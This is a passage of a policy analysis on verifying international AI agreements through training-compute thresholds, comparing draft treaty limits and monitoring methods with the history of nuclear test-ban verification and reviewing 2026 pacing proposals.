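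Regulators currently rely on developers to count their own compute. Checking a declared figure is harder, and most ideas for doing so build on Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* A developer would keep records of its training run, and inspectors would later repeat parts of the calculation to see whether they get the same result.

Baker and colleagues would combine this with sensors in the data centre. Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work on chips both sides trusted. They would also estimate the total compute used from measurements such as electricity consumption. If the declared work accounted for much less than the total, the owner would have to explain the rest. For this to work, engineers still need to find ways to predict how much power a given piece of work should draw, and to detect programs or data designed to deceive a partial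 rerun.

Secrecy is a further obstacle, since a company's code and data are among its most valuable property and a military's may be classified. Harack and colleagues propose that the two sides jointly build a neutral data centre to run the checks. The owner would first hand over a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that fixes a file's contents without revealing them. When the file later arrived at the centre, inspectors could confirm that nobody had changed it. They would learn whether the run complied without seeing the code.

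Using CORRTEX also required the host country's consent, but the United States already had a working version when it offered the method to the Soviet Union in 1986. The table shows how developed the AI methods are.

| Method | Task | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Detection | Work today for sites above about 10 megawatts |
| Sales and ownership records | Detection | Work today for most chips, but seldom show where they are |
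| Tracking every new chip from the factory | Detection | Proposal |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | All three tasks | Available today, with uncertain results |
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Identification | Established in nuclear safeguards; proposal for AI |
| Confidential computing | Identification and measurement | On sale in some chips, but not yet secure enough against a hostile state |
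| Devices on network cables | Identification and measurement | Early designs that still need development and testing |
| Rerunning parts of a declared run | Measurement | Research stage |
| Estimating total compute from power use | Measurement | Research stage |
| Neutral data centre | Measurement | Proposal |

### Thresholds in draft treaties

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four specify levels of compute: the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which describes a "Compute Pause Button" built into the control of chips. Two of the four also limit cluster speed, and the table converts those limits into an equivalent number of H100s at 16-bit precision.

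| Proposal | Cap on a training run (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring required above (FLOP) | Limits on the size of a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of existing models | 10²² | Monitored above 16 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence above about 100 H100s, cap at about 10,000 |
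| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence above about 1,000 H100s, cap at about 100,000 |

The highest cap is 1,000 times the lowest, so drafters who agree that compute is the right unit still disagree widely about how much of it is dangerous.

Some drafters chose compute because the rules they preferred were not workable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might allow dangerous development only after international approval of the developer's case that it was safe. It uses pre-training compute instead because safety research is not advanced enough for such approval to work. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training.

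The drafters set the 10²⁴ FLOP cap mainly by judging how dangerous models would be. The cap is somewhat below the compute used for strong models of 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They did not expect models trained below the cap with the methods of the time to be dangerous, and they wanted a margin in case methods improved. They cite the 1974 treaty as a precedent for numerical caps. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were already above 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these are free to download, so governments could not prevent their use. The draft therefore limits how much further training anybody may give them.

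Monitoring played a larger part in the choice of the 16-H100 limit. Any cluster above that size must be in a declared facility open to inspectors. A smaller one could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, which Scher and colleagues regard as harmless, but would need two years to break the 10²⁴ cap. Few individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues say they chose 16 partly because lower limits would be increasingly hard to enforce, though they think the limit might have to come down to eight.

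Even so, a cluster of 16 H100s is about 600 times smaller than those that satellites can reliably find. By the same arithmetic, 100 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ cap in about four months and 1,000 in 12 days. The draft therefore depends on other methods to find clusters of more than 16 H100s that satellites could miss. National authorities would search sales records, interview technicians and require owners to register their chips. Foreign inspectors would oversee the work and could demand to visit suspicious sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these methods may not be enough if a government sabotages the search in its own country.

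They also suggest that governments start with the data centres that are easy to find. Those with more than 100,000 H100s could come under monitoring in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. As a precedent they cite the 1963 treaty, which left out underground tests because these were hard to detect. But this order would give a government more time to hide its smaller clusters.

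Better training methods would undermine any of these numbers, since a dangerous model would need fewer chips every year and eventually only consumer computers. To address this, the draft would restrict research that would greatly reduce the computing needed for training or make AI chips more efficient. It would also let the head of the treaty's technical body change the compute thresholds immediately in an emergency. A change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it, and either country could veto it. A separate draft treaty by Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold.

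## Choosing an AI training trigger by what can be monitored

Draft treaties on AI begin to regulate training runs anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP. Drafters who cannot agree on which models are dangerous could instead ask which runs a rival government could check, and start the treaty's duties there. As premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. A treaty duty that nobody can check will not hold between rivals.
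2. Monitors can check training runs down to some size, but not below it.
3. The trigger therefore belongs at that size or above.

The American Joint Chiefs of Staff made a similar argument in the 1970s for a cap at the lowest verifiable yield. Governments give up less under a trigger than under a cap, since a developer can still carry out a run above the trigger after giving notice or admitting inspectors.

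### Whether an unchecked duty can hold

Rivals can keep to a limit they cannot check, as the United States and the Soviet Union seem to have done, at least roughly, before 1990. But doubts about compliance led to years of American accusations, and doubts about very small explosions have caused the same trouble under the zero-yield ban.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed the history of nuclear verification as a guide for AI, which he believed nobody had yet done closely. He looked at treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting the American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure, though a violation that nobody noticed would count as a success. Weaker systems did fail. International inspectors who concentrated on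 the sites that governments had declared repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections.

Baker argues that weak checks invite cheating because a government has less to fear, it has more reason to cheat before its rival does, and others are less likely to stop it in time. He acknowledges that this argument assumes governments trust each other very little, or see the treaty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

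That assumption is less safe for a trigger. A developer who hides a lawful run avoids an inspection and keeps the run secret from rivals, but could have trained the same model openly. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, analyzes a treaty of this kind between the United States and China. Both would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and an undeclared run would be a violation. Daley thinks both might want such a treaty if neither expected a small lead to last, because each would gain warning of what the other was doing. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would lose by giving warning, and better monitoring would not persuade it to join.

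The premise is therefore sound where a duty is burdensome or one secret breach could be decisive. It is much weaker for a duty to give notice, and it hardly applies within a single country, because a regulator can punish a company for a false report, a power governments don't have over one another.

### How far down monitors can see

The smallest explosion that seismologists could identify depended on how many stations they had and where. What monitors can detect in AI depends largely on whether the owner has declared the chips. In a declared data centre, inspectors could in principle watch a single rack. Elsewhere they have to find the building first, and satellites do that reliably only above about 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that watching known chips, and following new ones out of the factory, becomes more expensive as a threshold falls but not impossible, since monitors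 deal with each chip individually. Finding chips that are already hidden becomes impossible much sooner. If monitors cannot find them, the regime "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show", which was roughly the problem in Iraq.

The number of places to search also grows quickly as the power threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s. Those figures exclude other buildings that use as much power.

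To estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips, monitors also need to know how long the chips ran. With 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation, a hidden cluster of 9,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over four months and 2.8 × 10²⁶ in a year. The 100,000 H100s that a determined government might just manage to hide could do more than ten times as much computation in the same time.

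Outside declared sites, the smallest training run that monitors could detect is very roughly 10²⁶ FLOP if nobody is hiding anything, and perhaps ten times larger if a capable government is. This limit really depends on the number of chips, so a developer willing to train for longer can do a larger run on the same chips without being detected.

### Whether the trigger belongs at the floor

No nuclear test limit in force has been set at the smallest explosion that monitors could check. The 1974 cap and the 1990 triggers were far above that level, and the zero-yield limit is below it. The House of Representatives voted for a one-kiloton cap in the 1980s, but it never became law.

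Governments have a good reason to start some duties below the floor. Declarations from honest developers give monitors examples to learn from, as announced explosions did for seismologists. A government that has to declare every run above 10²⁵ FLOP might well hide one of that size, but if the trigger were 10²⁶, it could legally keep the same run secret.

The drawback is that the rule burdens only honest developers. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, expect American companies to obey any AI treaty because the courts would enforce it, and the Chinese government to make sure its own companies did not. An honest developer that obeys alone loses little if it only has to give a short notice, but it could lose months if it has to wait for a foreign inspector's approval.

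Drafters could therefore reserve inspections and approvals for training runs that monitors would probably detect even if nobody declared them, and set a lower trigger for declarations, which are less of a burden.

### The margin around 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose a treaty requires inspections from 10²⁶ FLOP, the level in California's law, and monitors can estimate a run's compute to within a factor of 2 in 95 percent of cases. By the margin rule that applies to yields, monitors who want to avoid false accusations should raise the alarm only when their estimate reaches 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They will then reliably catch only undeclared runs of at least 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

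| True size of an undeclared run (FLOP) | Chance that the estimate sets off the alarm |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 2.5% |
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 21% |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 50% |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 87% |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 97.5% |

Duties therefore have to begin well below the size at which a hidden run would matter. If two governments decided that neither could tolerate a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP, they would have to put the trigger at a quarter of that, 2.5 × 10²⁵. The ratio in the 1990 protocol is almost the same, since inspections began at 35 kilotons and the cap was 150. This is probably a coincidence, because the methods available by then had an uncertainty factor nearer 1.3.

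A factor of 2 is currently optimistic for AI. For a monitor who knows only how many chips ran and for how long, the possible training compute spans a 13-fold range, or a factor of about 3.6 either way. If 95 percent of estimates fell within that range, monitors would reliably catch breaches of a 10²⁶-operation trigger only once runs reached 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. To reliably catch runs of 10²⁶, governments would have to impose duties starting below 8 × 10²⁴, which is lower than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

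They can recover some of this margin because a false alarm does less harm at a trigger than at a cap. A monitor could query every run it estimates at above 10²⁶, instead of waiting for an estimate of 2 × 10²⁶. If its estimates are accurate to within a factor of 2, it would then reliably catch undeclared runs from 2 × 10²⁶ upward. About half of the developers who stopped exactly at the trigger would be queried unnecessarily, but they could answer by showing their logs.

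Another option is to attach the duty to the site, so that nobody has to estimate how much computation a run uses. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 6,500 H100s working at full speed with 8-bit numbers, so a smaller site cannot do it in that time. A former American executive order used this type of rule. It required cloud companies to report clusters that had fast connections between chips and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. But site rules also cover many data centres that only serve customers, and a developer could avoid them by running for longer or combining smaller sites.

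### What the test limits teach

The nuclear record strongly supports the idea that monitoring decides the form of a rule more than its number. In 1974, monitoring needs shaped the treaty's provisions for named test sites and data exchange, but not its limit of 150 kilotons. Daley similarly reads the inspection quotas of 1963 as political judgments about how much doubt a government would accept. Drafters of an AI treaty who have only satellites will probably write rules about sites, while those who expect to see a developer's logs can write rules about training runs. In either case, they will need other grounds for choosing between a threshold of 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations.

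Starting duties well below a cap is another strong lesson, though the support for it comes more from reasoning than from history. Testing ended so soon after the 1990 protocol took effect that nobody knows how well the arrangement would have worked in a serious dispute.

There is only weak evidence that it helps to agree on a tolerance before the first dispute. The oral understanding about slight breaches did not prevent the accusations. It was vague, and the dispute was really about the test-site bias, which it did not cover. A precise tolerance might have worked better, but nobody tried one. AI developers should rarely overshoot by accident, so they would benefit less from a tolerance for small breaches than from an early agreement on which operations count and how far an outsider's estimate must exceed the trigger before anyone makes an accusation.

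The clearest lesson is that calibration should not wait for ratification. Because the 1974 protocol tied the data exchange to ratification, American officials spent years accusing the Soviets of violations on the basis of a correction that was probably too small. Governments could calibrate AI monitoring now by having a company run a training job of known size while outsiders estimate that size from power use and network traffic. The results would replace the assumed factor of 2 with a measured one. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. He thinks AI cannot wait that long and suggests short rounds of tests, perhaps unofficial at first. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on a small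 group of engineers already working on technology that could make a slowdown possible.

There is also strong evidence that a categorical line replaces disputes over measurement with disputes over definitions. Under the zero-yield ban, nobody has to estimate kilotons, but governments have had to argue about which experiments count as explosions. A similar problem has already appeared in AI. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable, and they admit that this category is hard to define precisely.

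Baker also concludes that strong verification systems grow out of weak ones. International inspectors started with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The two superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. He therefore recommends building a limited system for AI soon, with legal powers that governments can extend quickly. He expects that, with enough preparation, the problems of secrecy, cost and missing legal authority will be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. This lesson is less reliable as a forecast than the others, because he draws it from systems that succeeded. Better seismic monitoring, for instance, never led to a lower cap than 150 kilotons.

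### Where the analogy fails

A kiloton did the same damage in 1996 as in 1974, but a given amount of training compute produces a more capable model every year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold for the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. The table applies the lowest and highest rates, and one in between, to a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today.

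| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until 10²⁶ FLOP is enough | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 24 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

The smallest dangerous training run tends to shrink over time, so governments would have to keep lowering the trigger to cover the same danger. Meanwhile, the smallest run that monitors can check tends to grow, because newer chips do more work for each unit of electricity, so a building just small enough to escape a satellite can hold more compute every year. In nuclear testing, the smallest explosion that monitors could check fell over the decades, while the danger of a given yield stayed the same. A rule that the trigger must never go below what monitors can check would have been tolerable for explosions, but for AI it would eventually stop governments from covering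 the runs they were worried about.

Training runs also give outsiders no signal comparable to the shaking from a nuclear test, and measuring danger directly would be even harder. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that no comparable method exists for detecting harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Researchers' methods for studying what happens inside models do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. This favours keeping compute as the trigger for now, since chips and electricity are at least physical.

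Unlike a nuclear explosion, an AI training run could be stopped halfway, but only if monitors found it in time. A nuclear test uses up the bomb and teaches the tester something, while a training run leaves the developer with a finished model that anyone who has the file can copy. Daley says that a regime that detects a forbidden run only after that point provides information, not warning. An AI treaty would therefore need to limit how long detection may take, as well as how large an error monitors may make.

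Finally, AI has no clear equivalent to a zero-yield limit. The test ban could forbid every nuclear explosion because governments had largely given up on using them for canals and gas wells. The chips that train a dangerous model also run search engines and hospital software. The nearest equivalent to zero is to switch the chips off, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as the last resort that would still work if every other check left doubts. That would also stop all the harmless work on those chips. Any milder rule needs either a measurement or a definition of which work is harmless.

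### The case against compute triggers

Critics of compute triggers can argue that drafters regulate training compute because they can count it, while the danger increasingly comes from other sources. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for AI models already in use, lists four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model it already has, or use far more compute than usual when the model answers questions.

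A fixed threshold also catches more ordinary work as training compute grows, and one that covered only a few exceptional models when legislators wrote it can cover a large part of the industry a few years later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years.

Slowing down large training runs may not slow down research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that if governments only delay runs, companies will keep finding better methods and store them up, which he calls a "software overhang". Capabilities could then jump once regulators approved the next run, and another country could steal the methods in the meantime.

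*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives the best reply, arguing that compute is an indirect but practical proxy. The paper favours compute because it is objective and lets regulators act before a dangerous model exists. To keep thresholds current, it proposes that an expert panel meet regularly and adjust the number with the help of tests of what models can do. This works only if the panel can keep up. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, a yearly review may be enough. At the fastest estimates, the panel would need to meet every few months, and rival governments would have to accept its decisions without negotiating each one.

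The objections are much stronger against a cap than against a trigger, because a misplaced trigger does less harm. Neither protects against a dangerous model trained below the threshold, but a trigger can at least give regulators evidence that the threshold has become too high.

Some critics would replace the trigger. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would set thresholds at the point where AI systems that automate AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing AI. This trigger is closer to the danger than a FLOP count. But only the company can easily observe it, so it would suit a domestic law better than a treaty with a rival, at least until verification technology improves. For this reason, Fist, Khan and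 colleagues want governments to speed up work on that technology.

### The case against putting verification first

Dodge and Hochberg think verifying AI limits is nearly impossible against a hostile government, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign and an inspector counting equipment would see no difference. They add that China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so a treaty that slowed everyone down would help it catch up, and that China would cheat. They think the United States should deny its rivals chips and chip-making tools and develop AI as fast as it can.

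The article's example of the legal brief and the phishing campaign is a good argument against trying to inspect how people use a model. It has little bearing on large training runs, which need thousands of chips in buildings with power and cooling. (According to a note in the article, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, and the two authors edited it.) The article's preferred policy also depends on knowing where the chips go. The article describes how three men in Singapore faced fraud charges over servers containing restricted chips, and how at least 11 Chinese organisations tried to get access to such chips through cloud services. These cases are evidence of gaps in chip tracking, but those gaps would weaken export controls as much as they would weaken a treaty.

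Dodge and Hochberg also cite the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance, but that record differed between treaties. American officials were hesitant about alleged breaches of the 150-kiloton limit but firm about breaches of the biological weapons treaty, which still has no standing verification system. This is better evidence that unchecked duties are fragile than that checks should be given up. Dodge and Hochberg's argument about interests is stronger. If one side expects to win the race, or the other expects to gain only by cheating, no trigger will bring them to an agreement.

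Daley argues that better monitoring can also make agreement harder. He contrasts missile silos, which are easy to see and have no civilian use, with biotechnology, where the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon. Data centres are somewhere in between. An inspector who checks a training run may also learn how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, or how a company organises its most valuable work. The inspected government therefore restricts access, which leaves doubts about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand stricter checks, which reveal more secrets.

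He suggests designing systems that separate proof of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected side see what the monitors have collected. He says it is still conjecture whether this would work against a major power's intelligence services. His argument also applies to the conclusion that a trigger should wait until monitors can check it, because an opponent of an AI treaty could refuse inspectors and then call the trigger unverifiable, much as the White House did with seismic stations in the 1980s. Inexpensive declarations that start early leave less room for this, because they produce evidence before anyone has settled how much certainty is enough.

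### Proposals of 2026

Several groups are now trying to build the tools before there is a treaty. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of leading technology companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (CNA, *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

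The signatories agreed on little else. In comments collected in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he thought having a plan would be better than panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

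The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals, wants to start with reports from the companies themselves. Under Lifland's scheme, companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute between developing AI, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check these reports. He argues that nearly every rule short of shutting down the chips needs such reports, because the obvious way to cheat is to do forbidden work on chips nobody is watching. A rule about single training runs has this weakness too, so auditors would need to know what the other chips are doing.

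Larsen and Dean would add a cap on the share of compute that goes into making AI more capable. In their hypothetical example, a company cuts that share from 64 percent to 19. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the start of very rapid AI self-improvement by a year. They do not think a year would be enough, and they say they are not very confident in the details. Their rule needs no FLOP threshold, so it would not become outdated as training methods improve. But outsiders could not check compliance without the company's logs, whereas satellites offer at least a rough check on a very large training run.

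Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that domestic rules could come first and expand into an international agreement later. They expect slower frontier development in the US to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer methods to steal. The nuclear powers similarly halted tests in the early 1990s before agreeing on a ban. But they could detect from abroad whether the others had resumed large tests, and no government has a comparable way to monitor its rivals' training runs.

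A treaty with numerical limits on AI still looks distant. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. At the summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The American treasury secretary said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That is a categorical rule rather than a numerical limit, and neither side has said how it would check the other's compliance.

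The first trigger the United States and China negotiate may concern accidents instead of training. In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one has to notify the other.
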